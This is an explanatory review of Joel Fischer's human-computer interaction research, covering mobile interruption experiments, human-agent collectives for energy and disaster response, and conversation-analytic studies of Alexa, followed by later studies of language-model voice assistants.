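# Joel Fischer: Research on People, Software Agents and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

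## Career outline and doctoral work on mobile interruptions, to 2011

Joel Fischer is Professor of Human-Computer Interaction (HCI) at the University of Nottingham in England. HCI is the study and design of how people use computing systems. A typical question in the field is why people ignore a buzzing phone in a meeting but check it in a queue. Fischer mostly studies systems that act partly by themselves, including software agents (programs that make decisions or act on a person's behalf), voice assistants, robots and, more recently, language models. In his university biography, he gives his aim as understanding how such technologies fit into everyday life and work.

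That aim makes his work relevant to trust in AI. Engineers can test whether a system does its job, but whether people rely on it, ignore it or work around it also depends on what they are doing at the time and who is with them. From 2020 to 2024 Fischer was research director of the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a national research programme. His doctoral work was on text messages and phone notifications and involved almost no AI, but it dealt with when it is acceptable to interrupt someone, a problem for any system that acts on its own initiative.

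### Posts and promotions

| When | Post |
| --- | --- |
| Probably before 2008 | Research assistant, Fraunhofer FIT, a German research institute |
| 2008 to 2011 | Doctoral student, Mixed Reality Lab, Nottingham |
| By September 2010 | Intern at PARC, formerly Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto |
| Between 2011 and 2016 | Postdoctoral researcher on ORCHID, a project on people and software agents |
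| Year unpublished | Assistant professor, Nottingham |
| Probably 2019 | Associate professor, Nottingham |
| By mid-2024 | Professor of Human-Computer Interaction, Nottingham |

The dates of Fischer's doctorate and of ORCHID come from his research page at the University of Nottingham. The assistant professorship rests on a weaker source, The Org's *Joel Fischer*, an unsigned online profile that gives no year for the appointment. The profile also lists a February 2008 start at Nottingham and two master's degrees, one in computer science and one in HCI.

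No source gives the year of Fischer's promotion to associate professor. He does not appear in the University of Nottingham's *Academic promotions 2015/16* (2016) or *Academic promotions 2016/2017*, or in its list for August 2018. The notice of the promotion from his school at the University of Nottingham is undated. The University of Nottingham's *Joel Fischer* profile gives him the title and dates from his time co-leading RoboClean, a factory-cleaning project that ran from November 2018 to April 2020. The most likely year is therefore 2019, though a promotion before August 2016 would fit the same evidence. The year he became a professor is also missing. Fischer's biography calls him a professor and appears to date from 2024, since it lists an award from that year and describes his Hub post, which ended that August, as current.

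### The Mixed Reality Lab and its methods

Fischer has stayed at the Mixed Reality Lab, the HCI research group in Nottingham's School of Computer Science, since his doctorate. The University of Nottingham's *Mixed Reality Laboratory* staff page lists him with both of his supervisors, Steve Benford and Chris Greenhalgh. It also lists Tom Rodden, one of his two examiners.

People in the lab build working systems and then study them in use. One example is Automics, a phone application that groups of theme park visitors used to make souvenir photo-stories. Fischer observed visitors using it in the park. This was a field trial, a study in which people use a working system in its intended setting or a close simulation of it. He already had some experience with this kind of work when he arrived at the lab. The earliest paper in his University of Nottingham publication list, from a 2007 symposium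 on pervasive games, is an evaluation of players' experiences in the game Epidemic Menace.

In his lab profile at the University of Nottingham, Fischer adds that he often studies such deployments through ethnomethodology and conversation analysis. Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make their everyday activities orderly and understandable to one another. For example, if a phone rings while a family is watching a film, whoever picks it up has to make that reasonable to the others, perhaps with an apologetic look or by leaving the room. An ethnomethodologist studies how people do this. Tolmie, Crabtree, Rodden and Benford wrote about such interruptions in "Are you watching this film or what?" (2008).

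Conversation analysis is the close, turn-by-turn study of recorded talk to find out how speakers coordinate. In its best-known example, from 1968, Emanuel Schegloff treated a telephone's ring as a summons and the "hello" as the answer, so that the conversation has begun before the caller speaks. Both approaches matter more in Fischer's later research than in his thesis, which relies largely on experiments.

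### What receptivity means

Fischer (2011), in *Understanding receptivity to interruptions in mobile human-computer interaction*, asked what makes a moment good for an interruption. Psychologists had already found in the laboratory that interruptions do least harm at breakpoints, the gaps between one part of a task and the next, when mental load drops. But a system can use that finding only if it can detect what the person is doing, which a phone in a pocket usually can't. Ho and Intille (2005) addressed this problem with wireless accelerometers that detected changes in posture and movement. People were more receptive to messages at those changes than at random times.

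Most researchers tried to predict what they called interruptibility, which is whether the receiver's situation makes it a good moment to interrupt. Fischer preferred the term receptivity, meaning the person's whole subjective reaction to an interruption, including the reaction to its content. *Effects of Content and Time of Delivery on Receptivity to Mobile Interruptions* (Fischer, Yee and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a message reading "It's a boy!", which is welcome at nearly any moment.

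The distinction led to a model with two kinds of factor. Local factors describe the receiver's situation regardless of the message, such as workload, company and place. Relational factors connect the receiver to the interruption, and for these Fischer borrowed a formula from the communication theorist Harold Lasswell: who says what to whom, in what channel, with what effect. By Fischer and colleagues' count, only one of the eleven influences on interruptibility that Ho and Intille had collected from earlier research was relational.

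He studied this outside the laboratory using experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people during their ordinary day and ask for a report on the spot. The method suits research on interruptions especially well because the prompt is itself an interruption.

### The 2010 experiment on content and time of delivery

The first experiment came out of a collaboration with PARC, where Victoria Bellotti supervised Fischer's internship. Fischer and colleagues recruited eleven co-workers, three women and eight men, for ten working days. The experiment sent them real content, whereas earlier studies had mostly interrupted people only to ask how interruptible they were.

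Each participant first rated 28 categories of information from 1 (not at all interested) to 7 (very interested). The researchers took that person's "good" content from three categories rated 6 or 7, and the "bad" content from three rated 1 or 2. Participants also set a ten-hour daily window and named three times within it when they expected to be receptive. The researchers added three other times, spread over the window. A server sent six text messages a day from web feeds, shuffling good and bad content across the six times. Everyone received all four combinations of content and time, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves.

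Participants had to reply as soon as possible with a "gut reaction" rating from 1 (low) to 7 (high), based on the content, how the interruption felt and the circumstances, such as who else was there. They rated the timeliness of the message separately. Every evening they answered a web survey about the day's messages, and the study ended with an interview.

The server delivered 641 messages and participants answered 418 of them, or 65.2%. Their mean gut reactions were:

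| | Time the participant chose | Other time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good content | 3.85 (98 replies) | 4.21 (107 replies) |
| Bad content | 2.85 (108 replies) | 2.84 (105 replies) |

The mean was 3.96 for good content and 2.86 for bad. An analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would produce, found this difference significant (F(1, 10) = 30.95, p < .001), with a large effect size (partial eta squared = .76). Neither time of delivery (F = 2.8, p = .125) nor its interaction with content (F = 1.93, p = .195) had a significant effect.

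Time of day may still matter despite the second result. Putting the F value for time through the formula behind the .76 gives about .22, which isn't negligible, but eleven people are too few to tell an effect of that size from noise. The observed difference was also the opposite of what would be expected, since messages got slightly better reactions at the times participants had not picked.

One explanation is that the manipulation may never have produced good and bad moments to compare, since participants rated their chosen times no more timely than the others (p = .12). One participant had picked times that looked free but found that "most of the times I actually was engaged with things". The other explanation is that people can leave a text until later, and several participants said they just didn't look when the timing was bad. Fischer and colleagues accept both as possible and say that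 clock time is an incomplete stand-in for timing.

Eight of the eleven interviewees said content had mattered more to their reaction than timing. Two put timing first, but one of them added that interesting content made a bad moment more forgivable. People seemed to judge whether a moment had been good partly by what had arrived, and no sensor could have detected that judgement beforehand.

The 223 unanswered messages do not appear to have been mainly the badly timed ones, since 112 were sent at chosen times and 111 at others. Half of the replies came within about six minutes, and excluding those that took more than half an hour did not change the main results.

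In the evening survey, people rated messages for interest, entertainment value, relevance and "actionability", the likelihood that a message would change what they did next. Gut reactions rose with all four, and each effect was significant. For interest, the average rose from 2.51 for low-interest messages to 6.04 for high-interest ones. Actionability had the largest effect, but the evidence for that ranking is thin because only twelve messages were in its top band. People also gave these ratings hours after their gut reactions, so a message that had pleased them at noon might well have looked more interesting by evening.

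For designers, the experiment suggests that asking users for their preferred notification hours may achieve very little, while asking what they care about helps. It doesn't show when a machine *should* interrupt somebody, because nobody recorded what participants were doing when the phone buzzed or how stopping affected them. The stakes were also low, as participants judged two thirds of the messages irrelevant and three quarters unlikely to affect anything they did. The results may therefore not apply to interruptions that need a prompt response, such as a fire alarm or a phone call.

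Six participants preferred to fetch information themselves, often because they wanted to control what they read and when, while only three preferred to have it sent. One participant objected that the phone was for "my own, close personal network".

### Phone activity as a signal

If people can't predict which moments will be good for an interruption, perhaps their phones can detect them. In the second experiment, presented at the MobileHCI conference in 2011 as *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity as Indicators of Opportune Moments*, Fischer, Greenhalgh and Benford tested a signal that needs no body-worn sensors. Someone who has just ended a call or read a text may be at a breakpoint, and the phone can detect both events.

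Twenty people, ten men and ten women, each used an Android phone with their own SIM card for two weeks. An app on the phone sent about six notifications a day, half at random times and half just after a call or after the person opened a text. Each notification led to a short task: rating the timing, typing a line about what they were doing, or photographing what they were looking at. The software logged every step, so the researchers could compare behaviour with the self-reports.

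Participants completed 1,380 of the 2,002 notifications. The median time to open one was 36 seconds at random moments, 19 seconds after a text and 10 seconds after a call. People were also less likely to leave a notification unanswered if it followed phone use, so the idea worked when judged only by behaviour.

Participants answered quickly after calls and texts, at least partly because the phone was already in their hand, but they rated these moments no more appropriate than random ones and the tasks no less of a burden. If anything, their median rating of the timing was slightly worse after calls and texts. In interviews they explained that when a call ended they were often in the middle of something else, such as ringing the next person or waiting for a reply. One compared a notification that arrived while they were reading a text to "a little child poking you".

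Fischer and colleagues concluded that these were opportune moments "to deliver, rather than to receive an interruption", so the benefit may go to the sender. This result is stronger than the one they had hoped for, because response time is easy for a system to measure. A designer who tuned notifications on response times alone would get better at reaching people with a phone in their hand, but would have no way of noticing that they minded.

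People also completed more of the multiple-choice tasks (78%) than the photo tasks (67%), and one participant pointed out that photographing the person opposite in a meeting is "not very socially acceptable". Fischer and colleagues noted that any scheme that holds messages back could delay urgent ones, because software would have to understand the content to identify them. They suggested using the method for things like news feeds and social-network updates, but not for calls, texts and email.

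The third study was the theme park trial of Automics, in which notifications tied to places in the park prompted visitors to take or annotate photos. Visitors liked these prompts when they had little to do, such as while queuing for a ride. But the application sent far more redundant notifications than planned, and visitors soon got used to them and ignored them.

Fischer concluded from the three studies that interruptions timed by context, such as phone activity or place, are more likely to come at a good moment than those people schedule themselves. This is plausible, but the studies had different participants and used different measures. The first measured gut reactions, the second mainly time in seconds, and the third used observation, interviews and logs. None compared self-chosen times with times based on phone activity in the same group of people.

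## Software agents in homes and disaster response, 2011 to 2016

In his thesis, Fischer studied software that chose when to send somebody a message. In his next project, ORCHID, the software made bigger choices, such as when to buy electricity for a household or which rescuer should go to which casualty. ORCHID ran from January 2011 to June 2016, according to his research page at the University of Nottingham. His long collaboration with Sarvapali Ramchurn and Tom Rodden began with this project.

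### ORCHID and human-agent collectives

Nick Jennings, a computer scientist at Southampton, led ORCHID, which also had groups at Oxford and Nottingham. The University of Southampton's launch announcement, *science to enable humans and computers to interact* (2010), reported a team of over 60 researchers and listed the defence company BAE Systems among the partners. Lowry (2015), on a University of Nottingham blog, gave the budget as £10 million, half of it from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The researchers had built 19 applications by the end of the project, according to UKRI's official project record, *HUMAN-AGENT COLLECTIVES*.

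In the project's terms, a human-agent collective is a group of people and software agents who work together, sometimes with the people leading and sometimes the agents. *On Human-Agent Collectives* (2014), by Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, gives the example of drones used after a natural disaster. The drones photograph an area on their own, but request human help when they have to manoeuvre in a tight space. As the rescue grows to hundreds of people, the coordinators leave more of the planning to software, but intervene when it misjudges how tired the responders are.

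Jennings and colleagues called this shifting of control "flexible autonomy". They also wanted "agile teaming", in which people and agents form a team for one job and then disband. They expected this to cause some trouble, because people tend to prefer stable teams they trust.

Ramchurn, an agents researcher at Southampton, contributed algorithms to the joint work, including methods for forming teams under limits of time and distance and for managing household electricity demand. Researchers had mostly tested such methods in simulations, without people who might get tired or refuse to go. Rodden, an HCI researcher, led ORCHID's Nottingham group and co-directed the Mixed Reality Lab. In 1994, Rodden had co-written a paper on using ethnography, the close observation of people at work, in system design. In Fischer's publication list at the University of Nottingham, the first paper with Rodden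 dates from 2012 and the first with Ramchurn from 2013.

### Attitudes to energy agents

Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so a grid that depends on them may need people to use electricity when it is plentiful. Changing the price through the day can encourage this. Few people want to watch electricity prices, so the task is well suited to a software agent.

Rodden, Fischer and three Nottingham colleagues wanted to know what people would think of such an agent before anyone had built the grid around it. For *At Home with Agents*, presented at the HCI conference CHI in 2013, they made a whiteboard animation, in which a hand draws pictures while a narrator explains them. It covered the present energy system, then the near future, and finally agents managing electricity in the home. Seventeen people aged 25 to 77, who all regularly dealt with their household's energy bill, watched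 it in four focus groups and discussed each part in turn.

Most of them felt they ought to take more interest in their energy use but didn't want to. An agent could have saved them the effort, but their first reaction was alarm at losing control in their own home. One said that if a machine tried to tell them when to put the washing on, "I'd probably break it".

The participants' deeper objection was to the energy companies, which they saw as exploitative. They could imagine an agent that held the companies to account on their behalf, but not one that the companies supplied. "Who's going to own the agent?" one participant asked. They worried more about companies profiting from the data than about monitoring itself.

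Rodden, Fischer and colleagues drew four recommendations from this. Designers should make clear who owns an agent and what it may do, give people access to their data and let them swap one agent for another, have the agent account for its actions, and let people withdraw consent at any time. These are sensible, though they rest on 17 people's reactions to a cartoon. The sessions also opened with a demonstration of a price-comparison website, which may have made people think about overcharging. And how people say they would react to a washing machine that tells them what to do is weak evidence of how they would react after living with one.

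### A month with a laundry agent

For *Doing the Laundry with Agents* (2014), Costanza, Fischer and colleagues installed a system called Agent B in ten UK households for at least a month. The system used fictional electricity prices that changed every 15 minutes based on real data, falling when British wind turbines produced more and rising with national demand.

Each household also had a simulated battery that held enough for roughly one and a half to three washes. The agent charged it when electricity was cheap. Because the battery slowly leaked, charging too early wasted money, so people had to book their washes to let the agent time the charging. They picked a washing programme and saw a calendar of the next seven days, coloured from green for cheap to red for expensive. If the forecast price of a booked wash later rose by more than a set amount, the agent sent a text message suggesting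 a cheaper time, which in some cases the person could accept by replying "GO".

To make the prices matter, the researchers gave each household a budget of £50, deducted the cost of its washing and paid out whatever was left.

The households made 155 bookings, on average about 26 hours ahead. They booked 77% of their washes and did only 26 without booking. Those figures imply about 113 washes, about 87 of them booked, so people probably left many of their bookings unused. One student deliberately booked several slots in a row because he couldn't tell days ahead when he would have enough dirty clothes. Spare bookings like these are misleading information for an agent that charges a battery according to the calendar.

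How well the system suited people depended on their existing laundry habits. A couple who already planned their washing found the system "just like an extension of it". A man who worked from home and washed when the sun was out found it hard to book far enough ahead. One mother, who adapted most to the prices, let a good drying day pass because the slot was expensive. She also ran smaller loads because they were easier to plan, which may have used more electricity overall.

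No participant replied "GO". They wanted to look at the calendar and choose for themselves, although one thought he would have left it to the planner after a longer trial. Costanza and colleagues don't report how many of these offers the agent made, so the result is suggestive at best. It does fit another of their findings, that most participants hardly noticed the agent, which would have made it hard to trust with decisions. They thought the bookings were there to organise them, when the purpose was to tell the agent when to charge.

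Costanza and colleagues described the design problem as a trade-off between utility and convenience. A system that requires people to declare their plans can save more money, while one that predicts their plans takes less effort to use but is sometimes wrong. They concluded that no agent could fully account for the spontaneity of household life, so designers should let people use the system flexibly, for instance by booking an approximate period instead of an exact slot.

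### The AtomicOrchid game

Researchers can't easily test an experimental planner in a real disaster, so Fischer and his colleagues built a game called AtomicOrchid. Players run around a real place with phones while a fictional radioactive cloud spreads across the map. The researchers included running and time pressure because planning algorithms usually ignore exhaustion and stress.

Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (2017), describe the game and its trials, held on a university campus over an area of 400 by 400 metres. A session lasted 30 minutes and worked as follows:

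1. Each field player takes the role of medic, transporter, soldier or firefighter. Other players sit in a headquarters (HQ) nearby.
2. The field players must carry targets to safe zones before the cloud arrives. The targets are victims, animals, fuel and uranium, and each needs two players with the right pair of roles. Fuel, for example, needs a soldier and a transporter.
3. Only HQ sees the whole cloud. A field player has just a radiation reading for the spot where they stand, and dies in the game after too much exposure.
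4. A planning agent works out who should team up, which target they should fetch and where they should take it.
5. The two players accept or reject the task on their phones.

The agent treated the game as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads with some probability to a new situation. It searched for the actions that would rescue the most targets with the least effort, measured mainly by distance travelled. Computing an exact answer would have taken too long, so it computed an approximate one. It first planned as if everyone would agree, then prepared alternatives for each combination of refusals. If a soldier refused a task, the agent planned again without assigning that task to that soldier.

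The team first ran two sessions without the agent. Field players mostly made plans with whoever was standing next to them, and HQ had little influence beyond warning them about the cloud.

### On the loop and in the loop

The next two versions differed in how much control HQ had over the agent. With a human *on the loop*, the agent sent instructions straight to the field players, while HQ watched and could intervene only by text message. With a human *in the loop*, HQ requested a plan, edited it if necessary and approved it before players saw it. A field player could still press "reject", but this only sent HQ a request to reconsider.

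Sixteen people, mostly students, took part in the two on-the-loop sessions. When the agent kept a pair together and gave them a new task after they had finished one, they complied in 21 of 23 cases. Compliance fell to 50% when it asked players to form new teams after a task, and to 22% when it interrupted a task already under way. Players followed one of 17 instructions to join somebody far away.

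Recordings of the players help to explain the refusals. In one episode, two players were walking towards a target when the agent told one of them to team up with somebody else. "Do they know we are already on the task?" his partner asked. Six seconds after its first instruction, the agent assigned the same player yet another partner. The pair argued about whether to go, and the partner, who now had no task of his own, followed behind. Fischer and colleagues call such delays and disagreements the "social cost" of re-forming teams, which the planner could not take into account.

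Refusals also affected other players in ways that the people refusing couldn't see. Whenever a pair rejected a task, the agent replanned for everyone, so players on the other side of the campus saw their tasks change for no apparent reason. HQ could do little to help, since players carried out only 5 of its 16 instructions.

For the in-the-loop version the team gave HQ a screen for editing and approving plans, with a "keep" box that protected a task from the next round of planning. The results of the two versions were:

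| | On the loop | In the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Tasks accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Tasks completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of all targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Fischer and colleagues found the rises in acceptance and completion statistically significant (p = .003 for both) and preferred the in-the-loop arrangement. But the share of targets rescued (last row), which matters most to the victims, hardly changed. Players on the loop rescued about the same share while ignoring or refusing half of the agent's instructions, partly because they completed some tasks without pressing "accept". Having a human in the loop seems to have reduced wasted instructions and argument.

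The significance tests also call for some caution because they treat every task as a separate observation, although all the tasks came from two sessions of each version and the same players took many of them. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed and that they had also improved the phone app, so the difference in results can't be attributed to HQ's approval alone. They offer the statistics as a supplement to their analysis of the recordings.

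Those recordings show that HQ's interventions could help or harm a plan. In one case the agent was about to reassign two players who were already on their way to a target, because one of them had forgotten to press "accept". The HQ player noticed, ticked "keep" and asked for a new plan, without the pair ever knowing. In another, an HQ player called the agent's opening plan "stupid" and swapped three of its four targets for ones right beside the cloud. Two players died and only one of the three tasks succeeded.

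HQ approved 34 of the agent's 45 proposals unchanged. Sometimes the players approved them quickly and without discussion, letting through team changes they might have caught. Fischer and colleagues called this complacency, and warned that more human checking could overload the person doing it.

### Fieldwork with Rescue Global

Although games played by students can show how a planner annoys people, they can't show how professionals work when lives depend on it. In 2013, ORCHID began working with Rescue Global, a disaster-response charity based in London. For *Building a Birds Eye View* (2015), Fischer, Reeves and colleagues joined 13 of the charity's members at Angel Thunder, a two-week search-and-rescue exercise, and focused on a three-day operation within it. The charity's team had to scout routes, landing sites and water for evacuating a town of about 3,000 people.

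The work centred on the "bird table", a large table with a paper map under transparent sheets. Team members drew on the sheets what they had learned from satellite images, tracking software and each other, and often noted where it came from.

The team had marked a reservoir as a possible water source, but a pilot looked at Google Earth and saw trees there. One member wanted to cross it out. The others left it on the map as a "point of note" for the senior officers, who decided to send people to look. They pointed out that in a real disaster there might be no internet connection to check with, and that Google Earth changes too. The commanding officer later explained that after a disaster, every existing map is out of date until somebody has gone there.

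A system that corrected the map would have removed both the reservoir and the record of doubt about it. Fischer and colleagues concluded that software for this work should let people leave a disagreement open until they need to settle it. It should also show who added each piece of information and why, run on light, portable equipment, work with whatever local maps are available, and let people fall back on pen and paper when it fails. With Rescue Global they planned an "augmented bird table", in which a projector and a camera would add digital information to the paper map without replacing it.

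The exercise didn't include a planning agent, so we can't learn from the fieldwork how professionals would respond to one. The fieldwork shows that much of the information such an agent would need is uncertain, and that experienced responders treat it as uncertain.

### The 2016 position

Fischer drew these studies together in early 2016 on a panel at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work in San Francisco. *Innovations in autonomous systems* (Emanuel, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the panel. His own statement, *Collaborations with machines*, is on the University of Nottingham's site.

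He argued that agents do well at the predictable and repetitive parts of a job, such as assigning people to tasks, but that success also depends on people's ability to handle the unexpected. He therefore thought designers should stop trying to give an agent a model of the entire world. Instead, they should start from collaboration rather than automation and ask what kind of interface would let people step in when something goes wrong.

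He also wanted designers to treat these systems as socio-technical (technology together with the people and practices around it) rather than autonomous. He noted that even the Mars rover Curiosity has points at which humans can intervene. Because homes and disasters need different solutions, he proposed that researchers build up a catalogue of questions to ask of every design, instead of offering general rules. He left it to the panel and its audience to start the catalogue, though some questions had already come out of his energy work, such as who has access to the technology and who owns the data.

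The division of labour in this argument depended heavily on the limits of the planners of the time. The AtomicOrchid agent had data only on positions, health, roles and the path of the cloud. It couldn't follow a conversation or ask a pair whether they were busy. Some of its failures were shallow, since a penalty for splitting up a team in the middle of a task might have prevented many of the refusals.

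Agents built on current language models remove much of this limit. They can read messages, ask questions, take plain-language instructions such as "don't split up people who are carrying something", and revise a plan when circumstances change. The assumption that people handle the unexpected is no longer a safe basis for dividing up the work. It was already doubtful in Fischer's own trials, where the HQ player who overruled the agent sent two people to their deaths in the game. Better reasoning still can't supply information that nobody has collected, so someone or something has to go and look at the reservoir.

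Fischer's case for accountability applies however capable the agent is. Focus group participants asked who would own the agent, which would matter just as much if it made no mistakes, since a highly capable agent could serve an energy company's interests very well. Players whose tasks kept changing because someone else had refused a task were owed an explanation even if the new plan was better. Jennings and colleagues had also asked who would be responsible for a collective's actions, and wanted agents to make their reasons available to the people working with them.

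This doesn't mean a person must approve every step. An HQ player who clicks "confirm" within two seconds is formally responsible for the plan but has hardly judged it. Such quick approvals become more likely as the agent improves and people have fewer reasons to check it. In some settings, a good record of what the agent did and why, and a real power to stop it, may make people more accountable than routine approval does.

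## Voice assistants in the home, 2016 to 2020, and later tests of the findings

Fischer and his colleagues built the agents for the energy and disaster studies themselves, but with voice assistants he could study a product that people were already buying. Amazon's Echo is a loudspeaker that carries out spoken requests through an assistant called Alexa. Companies advertised such devices as something you could simply talk to.

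Fischer worked mainly with Martin Porcheron and Stuart Reeves, two colleagues at the Mixed Reality Lab. Porcheron had started studying voice assistants during a PhD, and Reeves had worked with Fischer on the Rescue Global fieldwork. In 2017 Porcheron, Fischer and Sarah Sharples, a human factors researcher at Nottingham, published a study of friends using phone assistants in a café. The friends tended to go quiet after one of them made a request, and often rephrased each other's failed requests. With the Echo, the group could look for the same habits at home.

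### Recording the talk around a request

Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen had already interviewed users of voice assistants and found a wide gap between what people expected and what the assistants could do. But interviews depend on memory, and people rarely remember details such as who was talking when they asked for a song. In *Talking with Alexa at home*, Porcheron and Reeves (2018) explain that they wanted to hear what led to each request as well as what followed it. Conversation analysis suited this aim because it examines how each remark fits the one before.

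Porcheron built a recorder from a conference microphone and a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The microphone was always on, but the recorder kept only the last minute of sound. When it detected "Alexa", the word that activates the Echo, it saved that minute and recorded the next one, and kept recording if somebody used the Echo again. A button let people switch it off. The recorder was less reliable with some accents, as commercial assistants are, and the group had to adjust its sensitivity remotely. It probably still missed some requests, perhaps from the same people the Echo misheard.

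Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues presented the results at CHI in 2018, in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*. They had lent an Echo to each of five households for about a month. Three were couples and two were families with two children. The recorders captured over six hours of audio containing 883 requests, or roughly six a day per household.

### A request at the dinner table

All the transcripts in the 2018 paper come from one family, whom the researchers call the Kents: Susan, Carl and their children Emma and Liam, who are about ten. They had owned the Echo for a week or so when they sat down to dinner on Mother's Day.

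Susan says she would like to play Beat the Intro, a game of guessing songs from their first few seconds, "in a minute". Liam objects. Susan says "Alexa" anyway and pauses for about a second before naming the game. Carl says a quiet "yeah" during the pause, and then reminds Liam what day it is. The game doesn't start. Susan tells Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff", Carl tells him to eat the green stuff too, and Susan tries Alexa again. Carl says "and your brown stuff" while she pauses, and then she asks for the game.

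Most of this talk is for the family, not the Echo. Susan's announcement prepares the others for a game that will involve them all, and Carl's reminder tells Liam that today his mother gets to choose. After a week, Carl seems to know that a gap follows the word "Alexa", and he speaks in it without spoiling the request. Porcheron and colleagues found other people using the gap in the same way. They also found that families fell silent together once a request was under way, which made the device more likely to pick up the words and let everyone hear the response.

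The Echo responded to anyone in the room, so the family had to work out who was allowed to use it. A few minutes after the game, while Susan was looking something up on her phone, Emma told the Echo to resume some music that the children knew their parents might not like. Susan told her to hold on. Emma repeated the request more loudly, and the music started. Here a mother and daughter competed for control of the Echo, whereas participants in the energy focus groups had worried about companies controlling an agent in their home.

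### Why the group doubted that the Echo was conversational

Porcheron and colleagues call "conversational interaction" a misnomer for what people do with these devices. Their argument starts from conversation between people, in which the next speaker's response partly determines whether a remark counts as a question. If a father says "you could lay the table" and his son asks whether that was a question or an order, they are settling what the remark was.

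When Susan told the Echo to "set us a family quiz", it replied that it couldn't find the answer to her question. From a person, that might have been a comment on her wording, but the family took it as a fault and tried again. Designers had fixed the form of the device's responses in advance, so taking turns with it wasn't the same as having a conversation. Porcheron and colleagues therefore advised designers to think about requests and responses instead of designing conversations.

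The group partly built this conclusion into its method by choosing from the start not to analyse the Echo as a participant. The recordings are also less clear-cut. When the Echo failed to respond, Emma explained that "she" didn't like the request. Emma may well have been joking, but the joke treated the device's silence as a person's. The claim about the device is firmer than the claim about its users, because the transcripts show that its responses often didn't fit what people had said.

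### Progressivity

In *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design* (2019), Fischer, Reeves and colleagues returned to the same recordings with Rein Ove Sikveland of Loughborough University. Conversation analysts use "progressivity" to mean people's preference for keeping talk moving. When someone can't answer a question, they usually explain why ("sorry, I'm not from here"), or another person answers instead. Tanya Stivers and Jeffrey Robinson had described this pattern in talk between people, and Fischer and colleagues looked for it in talk around the Echo.

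The researchers divided each exchange into a request, a response and whatever the user did next, which shows whether the response was adequate. When one user, Rob, asked for a radio station and the Echo played it, he said nothing more because there was nothing left to do. Only a minority of requests went this smoothly, though the paper gives no figure.

Susan's quiz request is an example of an exchange that stalled. Emma repeated it almost word for word and got almost the same response. Liam added "please", to general laughter, and failed too. The likely problem was the word "set", which the Echo apparently didn't recognise as a command, but its responses didn't indicate this, so all three kept using the word. Porcheron wrote in *Getting it done with a voice interface*, a post for Horizon CDT, a Nottingham doctoral training centre, that the family never succeeded. However, the longer transcript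 in the 2018 paper shows that they did make progress. Carl guessed the right verb when he tried "enable family quiz", and the Echo offered a quiz with a similar name.

People recovered more easily when the response gave some indication of what had gone wrong. Rob once asked for white noise, drawing out the word "start", and the Echo responded that it was having trouble understanding. He repeated the request with a shorter "start" and it worked. Another time, Emma asked for Beat the Intro and the Echo offered her a station for "b b intro". She could hear how the device had misheard her and reject the offer at once. These cases are only suggestive, since Rob might have repeated himself whatever the Echo responded, and Fischer and colleagues say only that the response may have helped.

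They proposed five questions for designers to ask about each response:

1. Could it be shorter, so that the user can get on with the next step?
2. Can the user tell from it what the device has understood?
3. Could it give the user something to go on, such as what went wrong?
4. Can the user reply with more information than it asks for?
5. How can the user correct the exchange or end it?

The first and third questions conflict because people must listen to an explanation before they can try again. Fischer and colleagues thought an explanation was worthwhile if it saved the user from starting over, but preferred a brief response when the user had already failed several times. They also wanted speech recognition that processes words as people say them, and systems that treat a long pause or a laugh as a sign that the last response didn't help.

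### What a few homes can establish

Five households are enough to show that people do these things, but not how common any of it is, especially as the 2018 paper draws its examples from a single family in about its second week with the device. Readers can check the analysis against the transcripts. Without video, the researchers missed glances and gestures, which matter a great deal at a dinner table. Nobody tested the design advice by comparing families whose Echo explained its failures with families whose Echo didn't. Fischer and colleagues called their examples preliminary and noted that Stivers and Robinson had studied questions, whereas people mostly gave the Echo instructions.

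A later study suggests that novelty wasn't the whole explanation. In *Interacting with Alexa*, Senette (2026) followed an Italian adult with Down syndrome who used an Echo at home for nine months. Use held steady at about 600 to 850 interactions in most months and peaked in the early evening, mainly for music. The participant also retried failed requests less often over time. Senette takes this as a sign of better strategies, but the participant may also have given up sooner on requests that rarely worked. This is again a single case, and the participant was a very different user from the Kents.

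### Assistants built on language models

The Nottingham group's recordings predate voice assistants built on large language models. A current model would easily recognise "set us a family quiz", with or without "please", as a request for a quiz. It can also respond with clarifying questions and use what somebody said earlier. The 2018 argument that fixed responses rule out conversation therefore no longer applies as it stands. In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) sensibly argue that researchers should find out from recordings whether an exchange is conversational instead of assuming it.

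So far, recordings still show clear differences between talk with voice systems and talk between people. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 university students of German play spot-the-difference with a classmate and with an OpenAI voice model. Talk between classmates was quick and balanced, with many short turns. With the model, the students took fewer, longer turns and responded more slowly. They also paused less within their turns, which may suit learners well. The model took up more of the talking time than human partners did, even though the researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences. The comparison isn't entirely even, since classmates could meet face to face or on Zoom and both looked at pictures, while the model worked from written descriptions.

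Rudaz and colleagues compared two recordings of a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket using her phone's camera, first with ChatGPT's voice mode and then with a sighted helper over the phone. The helper spoke up about things the camera showed, but ChatGPT didn't initiate anything in response to the video. Rudaz and colleagues stress that their findings come from just these two recordings, and newer systems may behave differently. They also ask whether an assistant should take the initiative, since that means deciding what deserves the user's attention. Fischer began with a similar problem in his thesis, where the interruptions were only text messages.

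The claim that people don't treat the device as a conversationalist has held up less well. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports that blind and visually impaired participants tended to treat ChatGPT as human. It also describes a new problem, in which ChatGPT sometimes asked participants to check something by looking at it. Several participants developed ways of explaining their disability to get more suitable guidance.

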